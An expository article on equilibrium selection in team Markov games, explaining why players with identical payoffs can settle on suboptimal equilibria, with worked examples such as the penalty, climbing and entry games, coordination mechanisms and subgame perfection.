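# Equilibrium selection in team Markov games: why shared interests do not guarantee the best outcome

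## What is a team Markov game, and what counts as a solution?

A team Markov game models several players who act at the same time, over many steps, in a world that changes with their combined actions, and who all receive the same reward. It is a special case of the stochastic game, or Markov game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Shapley proved that such a game always has an equilibrium when it has two players with directly opposed interests, and Fink extended the result to any number of players with any mixture of interests. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, gives a typical example of the team version, in which a user sets several mobile robots or software agents to work on one task and all of them should share the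 user's utility function.

Nobody in such a game can gain at another's expense, but the players still have to coordinate, because the right action for one depends on what the others do. There may be several stable combinations of actions, not all equally good. Game theorists call the question of which one the players reach *equilibrium selection*.

### Best responses and equilibria

A table can describe a game that two players play once. Aumann and Sorin (1989) begin *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* with this one. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column without seeing each other's choice, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

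| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0 | 1 |

A *best response* is an action that earns a player as much as possible given what the others are doing. In the table, the best response to A is A, which earns 2 instead of 0, and the best response to B is B, which earns 1 instead of 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every player is making a best response, so nobody can gain by changing only their own action. The table has two, (A, A) and (B, B). Aumann and Sorin remark that rational players should obviously aim for 2, yet the pair worth 1 is "a perfectly good equilibrium". (B, B) qualifies because the definition compares a cell only with others in the same row or column, and (A, A) is in neither.

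Both of these equilibria are *strict*, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. When players can randomise, equilibria that are not strict also appear. In Boutilier's example, two agents each move left or right and receive 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. If each agent decides by tossing a coin, the pair of coin tosses is an equilibrium. Either agent would still earn 0.5 on average by going left, going right, or mixing the two in any proportion, so neither gains nor loses by changing alone. This equilibrium gives them half the reward they would get by both going left.

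Engineers who study team decisions call the same idea *person-by-person optimality*. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) defines it for two players who share a cost: each one's strategy must keep that cost as low as possible, given what the other is doing. The stronger property, *team optimality*, means that no change would lower the cost, even if both players changed strategy at once.

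### Adding states and time

In a Markov game the players face a table like the one above again and again, but the table depends on the current state, and their actions influence which state comes next. Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, give the definition that later work on learning builds on. With the discount factor written into it, a team Markov game is a tuple $(N, S, \{A_i\}, R, T, \gamma)$:

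- $N$ is the set of players and $S$ a finite set of states. Everyone sees the current state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to player $i$. A *joint action* $a$ contains one action for each player.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward when the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$. It is the same number for every player.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$.
- $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, is the discount factor: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size.

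The third item includes the word "expected" because Wang and Sandholm allow noise. Two players may receive different amounts on a given step, as long as the averages are equal.

A *policy* $\pi_i$ tells player $i$ what to do in each state, and a *joint policy* $\pi$ is one policy per player. Two functions measure how good it is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards when play starts in $s$ and everyone follows $\pi$. The Q-function gives the value of taking some joint action first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

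$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any joint policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking joint action $a$ in $s$ and playing optimally from then on. In a team Markov game, a Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player can raise the value by changing only their own policy.

For a fixed state $s$, the values $Q(s,a)$ for all joint actions $a$ form the payoff table of a one-shot game, which Wang and Sandholm call the *state game*. Each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so it depends on what the players do later. Wang and Sandholm use $Q^*$, which assumes optimal play afterwards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines the same game for any continuation values.

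The choice of continuation values affects which policies pass as equilibria, as a small example makes clear. In the first state only player 1's action has any effect. If player 1 stops, both players receive 1.2 and the game is over. If player 1 continues, they receive nothing yet and move to a second state, where they play Aumann and Sorin's table once and the game ends. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The state game at the first state then has these payoffs:

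| Player 1's action | If (A, A) follows | If (B, B) follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| **Stop** | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The joint policy "continue, then (B, B)" is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gets 1.2 by stopping and only 0.9 by continuing. But a state-by-state test with $Q^*$ accepts this policy, because continuing has the higher $Q^*$ payoff in the first column and (B, B) is an equilibrium of the second state's table. The same test rejects "stop, with (B, B) planned for the second state", even though that policy is an equilibrium.

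Wang and Sandholm write their equilibrium condition with $Q^*$. This works for them because they want optimal equilibria, and $Q^\pi$ equals $Q^*$ when the joint policy $\pi$ is optimal. For suboptimal policies, the condition has to use $Q^\pi$. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at every state, each player's choice is a best response in the table of $Q^\pi$. The proof assumes that play has some chance of starting in any state. Without that assumption, a Nash equilibrium doesn't require best responses at states that play never reaches, but subgame perfection does.

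### The best joint policy is always an equilibrium

In most games, finding even one equilibrium takes work. Some have none without randomisation: in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, somebody always wants to switch. With a common reward the matter is simple. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal joint policy and let player $i$ switch to some other policy $\pi_i'$ while the rest stay put. The result, $(\pi_i', \pi^*_{-i})$, where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$, is itself a joint policy, and no joint policy beats an optimal one. So for every state $s$

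$$V^{(\pi_i',\,\pi^*_{-i})}(s) \le V^{\pi^*}(s).$$

The common value is player $i$'s payoff, so player $i$ has not gained. The same holds for every player and every switch, so $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

Only the last step of the argument relies on the shared reward. That step fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can increase their own reward while lowering the total.

The converse is false, as *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) notes and (B, B) shows. Bad equilibria can also outnumber good ones. Wang and Sandholm give a game in which three players each choose one of three numbered actions. All receive 10 if the three numbers match, 5 if all three differ, and −20 if exactly two match. If one player deviates from a full match or a full mismatch, exactly two players match, so the game has nine strict equilibria among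 its 27 joint actions, three worth 10 and six worth 5.

*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) proves that every Nash equilibrium is team-optimal when the players choose from continuous ranges and their common cost is a smooth convex (bowl-shaped) function. If the cost is not at its minimum, at least one player can lower it alone. Aumann and Sorin's table does not have this shape, even if the players may randomise. If each player independently plays A with probability $t$ and B otherwise, their expected payoff is $3t^2 - 2t + 1$. As $t$ increases from 0 to 1, this payoff falls from 1 at (B, B) to two thirds, then rises to 2 at (A, A).

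### What a central planner can ignore

Imagine that one controller picks everybody's action. From the controller's side the joint action is just an action with several parts, and the team Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a changing world. The controller can solve it by value iteration: start with any guess at the values, replace each $V(s)$ with

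$$\max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') \Big],$$

and repeat until the numbers settle at $V^*$. Picking a maximising joint action in each state then gives an optimal joint policy. Garrido-Merchán states what this reduction guarantees. The controller's optimal value equals the highest value that any joint policy of the game can reach, and a deterministic joint policy reaches it. Together with the inequality above, this means that every team Markov game has at least one Nash equilibrium that needs neither randomisation nor memory.

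The controller's choice takes a lot of computation, since ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. But the controller has no selection problem, because it sets every player's action itself. If two joint actions tie for best, it can take either.

Separate players can fail to coordinate on an optimal joint action even when each has solved the whole decision process perfectly. In Boutilier's example, two agents who do this without communicating both know that (left, left) and (right, right) are optimal and worth 1, but if one acts on the first and the other on the second, they get 0. A central controller could toss one coin and send both agents the same way, earning 1 every time, while two agents who each toss their own coin earn 0.5 on average. Garrido-Merchán calls the reduction exact for centralised execution and only an analogy for decentralised execution, because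 it preserves the optimal value but doesn't give each player a rule for finding their own part. Such a rule requires something shared, such as a convention for breaking ties or a common random seed.

The planner's calculation still helps players who choose separately, because it splits the problem into one game per state. Boutilier observes that if the players know $Q^*$ and manage to play an optimal joint action in each state game, their policy over time is also optimal. That is why so much of the work on team Markov games studies one-shot games. The condition is hard to meet, though, because players who are still learning do not know $Q^*$, and the entries in their payoff tables shift as their partners' behavior changes.

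### Identical payoffs, common interest and no conflict

Writers use "common interest" for different kinds of games, and a result about one kind may not hold for another. In the narrowest usage, which defines a team game, all players receive the same payoff as each other from each joint action. Aumann and Sorin say such games have *common payoffs*.

They use *common interests* for a wider class of two-player games, those in which one payoff pair is strictly better for both players than every other pair in the table. The players must agree on the best pair but may rank the others differently. Every two-player common-payoff game qualifies, and so do many games in which the players' payoffs differ.

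The term *no-conflict* comes from Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 classification of the 78 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four cells without ties. They applied it to the 21 games whose expected outcome gives both players their maximum. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) extends the idea to sequential games with any number of players, calling a game no-conflict if every player has the same set of return-maximising joint policies. In a two-player one-shot game, this is equivalent to Aumann and Sorin's condition, because if the two players' sets of best cells coincide, those cells all contain the same payoff pair and every other cell is worse for both.

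The usages differ when payoffs are tied. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) extends the 1966 classification to tables with ties and requires a no-conflict game to have exactly one cell in which both players get their maximum. Boutilier's left-or-right game has two such cells, so it doesn't qualify. The paper excludes such games because the players have no particular reason to choose either action.

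| Game | Identical payoffs | Common interest; no-conflict (2022 definition) | No-conflict (2025 definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann and Sorin's table | yes | yes | yes |
| Left or right | yes | yes | no |
| Stag hunt | no | yes | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | no | no | no |

The stag hunt causes most of the confusion, because it is the usual illustration of players who miss an outcome that both want. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. In the version that Christianos and colleagues use, the first number is player 1's payoff:

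| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both hunters like (Stag, Stag) best, so the game has common interests. (Hare, Hare) is a second, worse equilibrium, much as in Aumann and Sorin's table. But this is not a team game, because the hunters' payoffs can differ. When one hunter goes for the stag and the other does not, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3. In a team game both would get the same payoff, so a player who abandoned the joint plan would lose as much as the partner.

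## Why can players who want the same thing end up with less than the best?

In a stag hunt, one hunter can go hungry while the other eats hare. Identical payoffs remove that risk, but not the bad equilibrium. In Aumann and Sorin's table, two players at (B, B) each earn 1, and both would prefer the 2 they would get at (A, A). To get there, both have to switch actions, and if only one does, both earn 0.

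### One change at a time

Nash equilibrium requires only that no single player can gain by deviating alone. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) defines a game by its players, their actions, their payoffs, and the groups of players who may deviate together. Nash equilibrium is the case in which every group has one member.

Allowing players to change their actions together can rule out some equilibria. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson and Paccagnan, 2023) studies teams in which groups of up to $k$ players can coordinate their actions. In a common-payoff game, a joint action is a *k-strong* Nash equilibrium if no group of $k$ or fewer players can raise the payoff by changing their actions together. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when $k = 1$. When $k$ equals the number of players, only optimal joint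 actions are *k-strong* equilibria, because the whole team could move to an optimum from any other joint action.

Sometimes a small group can move everyone to a better outcome by changing actions together. In Wang and Sandholm's three-player game, when all three have chosen different numbers, two players can switch together to the third player's number and raise everyone's payoff from 5 to 10. Allowing pairs to deviate therefore removes all six equilibria with a payoff of 5.

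In other games, players can escape a bad equilibrium only if the whole team switches together. Suppose $n$ players each choose A or B, and each receives $M > 1$ if everyone chooses A, 1 if everyone chooses B, and 0 otherwise. If everyone is playing B and any group smaller than the full team switches to A, the payoff drops from 1 to 0. This is true however large $M$ is, so the payoff at the bad equilibrium can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

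Economists and computer scientists measure such losses by the *price of anarchy*, which compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum. The example shows that no useful bound holds for all common-payoff games, even when large groups can deviate together, so finding one requires knowing more about the payoffs. Ferguson and Paccagnan obtain tight bounds for resource allocation problems by solving linear programs.

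### The penalty game and the climbing game

Much of the research on learning in teams uses two small payoff tables from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Researchers still use them to test coordination, for instance in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). In each table, player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

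In the *penalty game*, $k$ is a negative number:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **a2** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

A pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomisation, is a cell whose payoff is the highest in both its row and its column. There are three: (a0, b0) and (a2, b2), worth 10 each, and (a1, b1), worth 2. All three are strict. The other cells of the middle row and middle column contain 0, so a player who switches away from (a1, b1) while the other stays lowers the payoff from 2 to 0.

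That check doesn't depend on the two 10s. If they were 1,000 or a million, (a1, b1) would still be a strict equilibrium worth 2, so the loss from ending up there has no upper limit. The loss can also be close to the whole range of the payoffs. In a table with $M$ and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the payoffs span $M$ and the worse equilibrium falls $M - 1$ short of the better one.

The penalty $k$ causes a different kind of loss. Players receive it when one acts on the first optimal equilibrium and the other on the second, for example by playing a0 and b2, so it doesn't change the payoff of any of the three pure equilibria. Garrido-Merchán observes that when players independently choose their parts of optimal joint actions, the result in this game can be arbitrarily bad. A pair can therefore miss the best outcome by miscoordinating, in a cell where neither player would want to stay,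 or by settling at (a1, b1), where neither can gain by deviating alone.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) point out in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that players with no way to break the symmetry between the two 10s might focus on (a1, b1), which earns only 2, to avoid the danger of miscoordinating. If each player instead tosses a coin to choose between their two outer actions, the pair earns $(10 + k)/2$ on average, which is less than 2 when $k$ is below −6.

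The *climbing game* has a single best cell, so the players have no tie to break:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **a2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (a0, b0) worth 11 and (a1, b1) worth 7, and both are strict. The outcome (a2, b2), worth 5, is not an equilibrium, because player 1 can raise the payoff to 6 by switching from a2 to a1. Player 2 can then raise it to 7 by switching from b2 to b1. After that, neither player can improve the payoff alone. If player 1 alone switches to a0, or player 2 alone switches to b0, the payoff falls to −30.

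The 6 makes the corner unstable. Garrido-Merchán uses a similar table with 10, 6 and 4 on the diagonal, −20 in the two cells where the players mix up their first two actions, and 0 everywhere else. That table has three pure equilibria, including the 4, because the other cells in the 4's row and column are all 0. If the players start there, neither can improve the payoff by changing actions alone.

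When payoffs are identical, any player who gains by switching raises the payoff for everyone. A finite table contains only so many payoffs, so a series of such switches can't go in circles and must end in an equilibrium. Optimisation methods that adjust one variable at a time, such as coordinate descent, behave the same way. They stop wherever no single adjustment helps, even though changing several variables together might.

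When players take turns playing a best response, where they stop depends on where they start. In the climbing game, three of the nine possible starting cells lead to a payoff of 11 and six lead to a payoff of 7, whichever player moves first. In the penalty game, six lead to a payoff of 10 and three lead to a payoff of 2.

A pair at 7 can reach 11 without passing through −30. Player 1 could switch to a2, player 2 to b0, and then player 1 to a0, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 11 along the way. But a player who changes only when doing so raises the payoff would not take the first step, which lowers it from 7 to 0. To reach the optimum, both players must change at once or be willing to accept a temporary loss. The results of experiments with learning agents on these tables depend largely on how often exploration leads the agents to do either.

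### The same problem with continuous choices

The gaps between cells might seem to cause the trouble, as if players who could adjust their actions by small amounts would find their way to the best outcome. Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, give a smooth example in which they don't. Two robots on a line want to be far apart, but moving costs effort. Robot 1 chooses a number $x$, robot 2 chooses $y$, and both want to make the same cost small:

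$$\ell(x,y) = \tau\,(x^2 + y^2) + \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{x-y}{1.5}\right)^2\right), \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

The first term is the effort. The second is a penalty for closeness, which is 1 when the robots are in the same place and shrinks towards 0 as they separate. These are the costs at four points, rounded to three decimals:

| Choices $(x, y)$ | Effort | Closeness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
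| Both stay: (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One moves: (0.57, 0) | 0.162 | 0.866 | 1.028 |
| They move apart: (0.57, −0.57) | 0.324 | 0.562 | 0.886 |
| They move the same way: (0.57, 0.57) | 0.324 | 1 | 1.324 |

The third row and its mirror image (−0.57, 0.57) are the optima. The first row is an equilibrium because, if one robot stays at 0, the other can't lower the cost by moving any distance in either direction. The last row shows the result when each robot plays its part in a different optimum.

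This happens because the closeness penalty is nearly flat at its peak. Near the peak, the reduction in penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance between the robots. When both robots move, the distance doubles and the reduction is a little over three times as large, while the effort only doubles. One robot moving alone uses 0.162 in effort to reduce the penalty by 0.134, whereas both moving together use 0.324 to reduce it by 0.438.

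Second derivatives, which measure how the cost curves around a point, provide a general test. At (0, 0) the slope is zero in every direction, and the second derivatives form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \ell_{xx} & \ell_{xy} \\ \ell_{yx} & \ell_{yy} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/9 & 8/9 \\ 8/9 & 1/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a small move of $u$ by robot 1 and $v$ by robot 2, the change in cost is about

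$$\tfrac{1}{18}\left(u^2 + 16uv + v^2\right).$$

If only robot 1 moves, $v$ is 0 and the cost rises by $u^2/18$. If the robots move equally far in opposite directions, $v = -u$ and the cost falls by $7u^2/9$. The diagonal entries, which describe the robots' separate moves, are positive. The off-diagonal entries describe the interaction, and they are large enough here that the robots can lower the cost by both moving, though neither can lower it alone. The point (0, 0) is therefore a saddle, with a minimum along each robot's own axis and a maximum along the line $v = -u$.

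When each player controls many variables, each entry of the matrix becomes a block. A point with zero slope in every direction is a local Nash equilibrium if each player's diagonal block is positive definite, meaning that the cost curves upwards in every direction that player can choose. It is a local minimum of the team's cost if the whole matrix is positive definite. Probine and colleagues call a point that passes the second test a coordinated solution, and one that passes only the first a strictly uncoordinated solution. The tests are inconclusive when the curvature is exactly zero in some direction, because the point may or may not be a minimum.

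Whether the robots can get stuck at (0, 0) depends on $\tau$, the penalty on effort. If $\tau$ is below about 0.44, each robot gains by moving away even when the other stays at 0, so (0, 0) is not an equilibrium. If $\tau$ is above about 0.89, staying at 0 is the best the team can do. Only between these values is (0, 0) an equilibrium that is worse for the team than moving together, because neither robot gains by moving alone. The value 0.5 is near the lower end of that range.

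No such range exists when the cost is convex in all the players' variables together. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* proves that every equilibrium is optimal under this condition. The robots' cost is convex in $x$ near (0, 0), and convex in $y$, but not convex in the two together.

Probine and colleagues also prove that the cost stays constant along any smooth path made up entirely of equilibria. A team therefore can't move smoothly from an equilibrium with cost 1 to one with cost 0.886 without leaving equilibrium along the way.

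### Changes at several times

When players act repeatedly, reaching a better outcome may require several players to change their decisions at several time steps. Probine and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose one number at each of three time steps. They share a quadratic cost, which is 0 when all six numbers are 0. The block of the cost matrix for each player's own decisions is positive definite, so neither player can lower the cost from 0 alone. The two players together can't lower it either if they change their decisions at only one or two steps, but they can if they change them at all three. If both switch from 0 to 1, the cost rises by 1.2 when they switch at one step and by 0.8 when they switch at two, but falls by 1.2 when they switch at all three.

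The two robots then move over several time steps, with penalties for effort and closeness at each step. With six steps, the search found two coordinated solutions with different total penalties and one uncoordinated solution, not counting versions where the robots trade roles. In the uncoordinated solution, the robots swap places for no benefit. Choosing the moves jointly at steps 4 and 5 is enough to rule this out, so the robots can communicate less at other times. With ten steps, there were more bad solutions, including one where the robots swap places twice, and the best plan put most of its weight on coordinating from step 3 to step 8.

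Both coordinated solutions with six steps pass the test on the full matrix of second derivatives, but one has a lower objective value than the other. Second derivatives describe only the neighborhood of a point, so even a team that makes all its small adjustments jointly can stop at a local minimum.

### The entry game

In a Markov game the effects of a bad equilibrium can spread from one state to another. A two-state game, called the *entry game* from here on, is enough to see how. At state 1 each player chooses Enter or Out. If both choose Enter, they receive nothing yet and move to state 2. Otherwise both receive 6 and the game ends. At state 2 they play this table once, and then the game ends:

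| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 |

The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff at state 2 counts for nine tenths of its size when seen from state 1. Four joint policies are of interest:

| At state 1 | Planned for state 2 | Value at state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both Enter | A, A | 9 |
| Both Out | A, A | 6 |
| Both Out | B, B | 6 |
| Both Out | A, B (a mismatch) | 6 |

If play starts at state 1, all four are Nash equilibria. A player who deviates from the first gets 6 by staying out, or 0 by switching to B at state 2. In the other three, a player who switches to Enter alone still gets 6 because the partner stays out, and changing the plan for state 2 makes no difference because play never gets there. Even a planned mismatch at state 2, which is not an equilibrium of the table there, doesn't lower the players' payoff as long as they stay out.

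These three joint policies are worth the same, but they differ in how many changes the players must make to reach 9. If they plan A, A, both must change to Enter, which makes two changes. If they plan the mismatch, the player who intends B must also change to A, which makes three. If they plan B, B, both must change at both states, which makes four.

In the last case, a poor plan for state 2 makes Out the right choice at state 1. Suppose the players plan to play B, B at state 2 and meet to reconsider only state 1. Entering together would earn them $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, so they would rightly decide to stay out. They would then never experience the consequences of the poor plan.

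In longer games, players can have to change their actions in even more states before they gain anything. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier adapt a five-state game called Chain World for two players. If both play b, they receive 2 and return to the first state. If both play a, they receive nothing and move one state along the chain, except in the fifth state, where they receive 10. If their actions differ, they receive nothing and stay where they are. Ignoring the random errors included in the game, playing b everywhere is an equilibrium, because a player who tries a alone only loses the 2. If both switch to a in the first four states but still play b in the fifth, they receive 2 only once every five steps. Starting from the first state, they gain only if both switch in all five.

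### Which future goes into the table?

The state game at state 1 of the entry game depends on what the players will do at state 2. If both enter, they receive 9, 3.6 or 0. In every other cell they receive 6:

| | If A, A follows | If B, B follows | If a mismatch follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both Enter** | 9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| **Any other joint action** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A table built from $Q^*$ always has the first column's 9 in the Enter, Enter cell, while a table built from $Q^\pi$ has the value under the current joint policy $\pi$. If the players plan B, B, the $Q^*$ table shows joint entry as a gain of 3, but under that plan it would be a loss of 2.4.

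Players who haven't decided what to do at state 2 can't rely on either table. They need to know how likely they are to coordinate there.

If each player independently chooses A with probability $q$ at state 2, the expected payoff there is $10q^2 + 4(1-q)^2$. Entering is better than taking the safe 6 only if nine tenths of that payoff exceeds 6, which requires $q$ to be above about 0.81. Two players who each choose A three quarters of the time would therefore do better to stay out. At $q = 0.5$, entering is worth 3.15, which is less than it is worth if both players plan to choose B.

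In 1996, Boutilier split the problem into state games whose payoffs were the long-term values of coordinated policies. These values are based on the assumption that players will solve every later coordination problem, so a state where they have often failed to coordinate gets the same value as one where they always succeed.

### Adding the coordination mechanism to the state

Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, proposed a way to take the risk into account. Players usually have some procedure for settling on a joint action, which Boutilier calls a *coordination mechanism*. For example, they might randomise until their actions match and then repeat what worked, or they might learn from each other's past choices. At any time, the mechanism is in some condition, such as "no match yet" or "agreed on action a". Boutilier's method runs value iteration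 on pairs of game state and mechanism condition.

Write $s$ for the state of the game and $m$ for the state of the mechanism. In a simple form, the value of a pair satisfies

$$V(s,m) = \max_{d} \sum_a P(a \mid d, s, m)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s',m')\Big].$$

Here $d$ is a decision the players can carry out reliably, such as entering or avoiding a risky state. $P(a \mid d,s,m)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ results when they make that decision and leave the rest to the mechanism. After they see $a$, the mechanism moves to state $m'$. Ordinary value iteration maximises over joint actions, as if the players could always pick the best one. The extended version maximises only over the decisions they control and averages over the joint actions that may result.

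In the entry game, let the mechanism's state be an agreement on A, an agreement on B, or no agreement, in which case each player tosses a coin. State 2 is then worth 10 if the players have agreed on A, 4 if they have agreed on B, and 3.5 if they have no agreement. At state 1, they should enter only if they have agreed on A. The ordinary calculation gives state 1 a value of 9 in all three cases.

The method becomes more interesting when players face the same problem many times, because failing to match may help them agree later. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe a game, Opt In or Out, that resembles the entry game, except that the first player alone decides whether to go in. Staying out yields 6. Inside, the players receive 10 if they choose the same action, whichever it is, and −10 if they don't. If each picks at random, they match half the time and average 0, so the first player should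 stay out if they play only once.

Now suppose the game starts again after every payoff, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor from one round to the next. The players use a simple mechanism: inside, each tosses a coin until their actions match, and from then on both repeat the matching action. The mechanism has two states, matched and unmatched. Once they have matched, they earn 10 every round, which is worth

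$$V_{\text{matched}} = \frac{10}{1-\delta}.$$

If they have not, going in brings 10 or −10 with equal probability, so the immediate payoffs cancel out. What remains is an even chance of starting the next round matched. If they keep going in until they match, the value satisfies

$$V_{\text{unmatched}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,V_{\text{matched}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,V_{\text{unmatched}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_{\text{unmatched}} = \frac{10\,\delta}{(2-\delta)(1-\delta)}.$$

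Staying out for good is worth $6/(1-\delta)$. Two discount factors give opposite advice:

| | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched: keep going in** | 100 | 20 |
| **Unmatched: go in until they match** | 81.8 | 6.7 |
| **Unmatched: stay out** | 60 | 12 |

Players should accept the early losses if they are patient and avoid the risky state otherwise. The two options are equally good at $\delta = 0.75$. Ordinary value iteration would assign the first state a value of 100 or 20, and its policy would always be to enter the risky state.

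Errors in carrying out actions also lower the value of going in, even for players who have agreed what to do. In Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's experiments, each action sometimes has the effect of the opposite one. If that happens with probability 0.05, two players who both intend action a still match about 90% of the time, and going in is worth about 8.1 per visit. With a probability of 0.11, they match about 80% of the time and earn about 6.1, barely more than the safe 6.

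Boutilier's method takes more computation because it needs a separate version of each game state for every state of the mechanism. The coin-tossing rule needs only two versions, but a rule that counts all the partner's past actions needs one for every possible set of counts. Boutilier's paper also illustrates the benefits of generalising the mechanism so that players can apply what they have settled in one situation to others.

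The method also takes the mechanism as given, so its advice can only be as good as that mechanism. At $\delta = 0.5$ the unmatched players stay out in every round, so they never toss the coins that might have led them to agree. They earn 12 in total, but they would have earned 20 if they had agreed on an action before the first round.

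## Does subgame perfection remove the bad equilibria?

Three of the entry game's four Nash equilibria keep both players out. One of those three is an equilibrium only because play never reaches state 2, where the players' planned actions don't match. Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept, *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in 1965 to exclude such plans. A *subgame* is everything that can follow from a point where all players know what has happened so far. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Selten originally called these equilibria "perfect", but renamed them in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* so that he could use the word for a more demanding concept.

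In games where everyone sees all past actions, an equilibrium is subgame perfect if, after every possible history, no player can do better by switching to another strategy for the rest of the game (Maskin and Tirole, 2001, *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*). Maskin and Tirole call a strategy Markov if it depends only on the parts of the history that still affect payoffs, which in a team Markov game means the current state. A *Markov perfect* equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies. Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly for its simplicity, since players ignore anything that matters only because others pay attention to it.

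Checking every alternative strategy after every history sounds like endless work, but a shortcut exists. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, gives the theorem behind it. If no player can gain by changing one action at one point and then returning to the plan, the strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. The theorem requires that events in the distant future matter very little, as they do when rewards are bounded and players discount them. In a team Markov game, this is the best-response test with $Q^\pi$, applied at every state whether or not play can reach it:

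$$Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(s)\big) \;\ge\; Q^\pi\big(s,(a_i,\pi_{-i}(s))\big) \quad\text{for every state } s,\text{ player } i \text{ and action } a_i.$$

These are the results for the entry game:

| Joint policy | One player changes at state 2 | One player changes at state 1 | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Enter; A, A | 0 instead of 10 | 6 instead of 9 | yes |
| Both Out; A, A | 0 instead of 10 | still 6 | yes |
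| Both Out; B, B | 0 instead of 4 | still 6 | yes |
| Both Out; A, B | 10 or 4 instead of 0 | still 6 | no |

Subgame perfection rules out only the policy with the planned mismatch. Two equilibria worth 6 remain alongside the one worth 9, and all three are Markov perfect because their policies depend only on the state. Removing the mismatch therefore doesn't change the range of possible payoffs. The second policy survives because a player who enters alone neither gains nor loses, so stricter concepts based on weak dominance or small mistakes can rule it out.

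### When players take turns

If the players instead move one at a time and see every earlier move, every subgame perfect equilibrium of a finite game with identical payoffs earns the highest payoff available.

The proof works backwards. At the last move, the player whose turn it is picks an action with the highest payoff, which is also the highest for everyone. At any earlier move, if equilibrium play earns the most possible in each subgame that could follow, the player compares these amounts and chooses an action that leads to the largest. No joint plan from this point could do better, because any plan must begin with one of the same actions. Repeating this step extends the result to the start of the game. The argument also holds when there are chance events, because players who do as well as possible after each outcome also do as well as possible on average.

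Ties are harmless too. When payoffs differ, an indifferent player may choose the action that hurts someone else, but when payoffs are identical, a tie for one player is a tie for all, so either choice can still lead to the optimum. The players don't need a convention for breaking the tie, because whoever moves next can see what the previous player did. If one agent in Boutilier's left-or-right game moves first, the other goes the same way.

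Subgame perfection removes a bad equilibrium from a sequential version of the climbing game. Suppose player 1 chooses a row and player 2 sees it before choosing a column. Player 2's best replies to a0, a1 and a2 earn 11, 7 and 5, so player 1 chooses a0 and they get 11. The sequential game still has a Nash equilibrium worth 7, in which player 2 plans to play b1 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 responds with a1. Subgame perfection rules this out because player 2 would not stick to b1 after seeing a0, when b1 earns both players 41 points less than b0.

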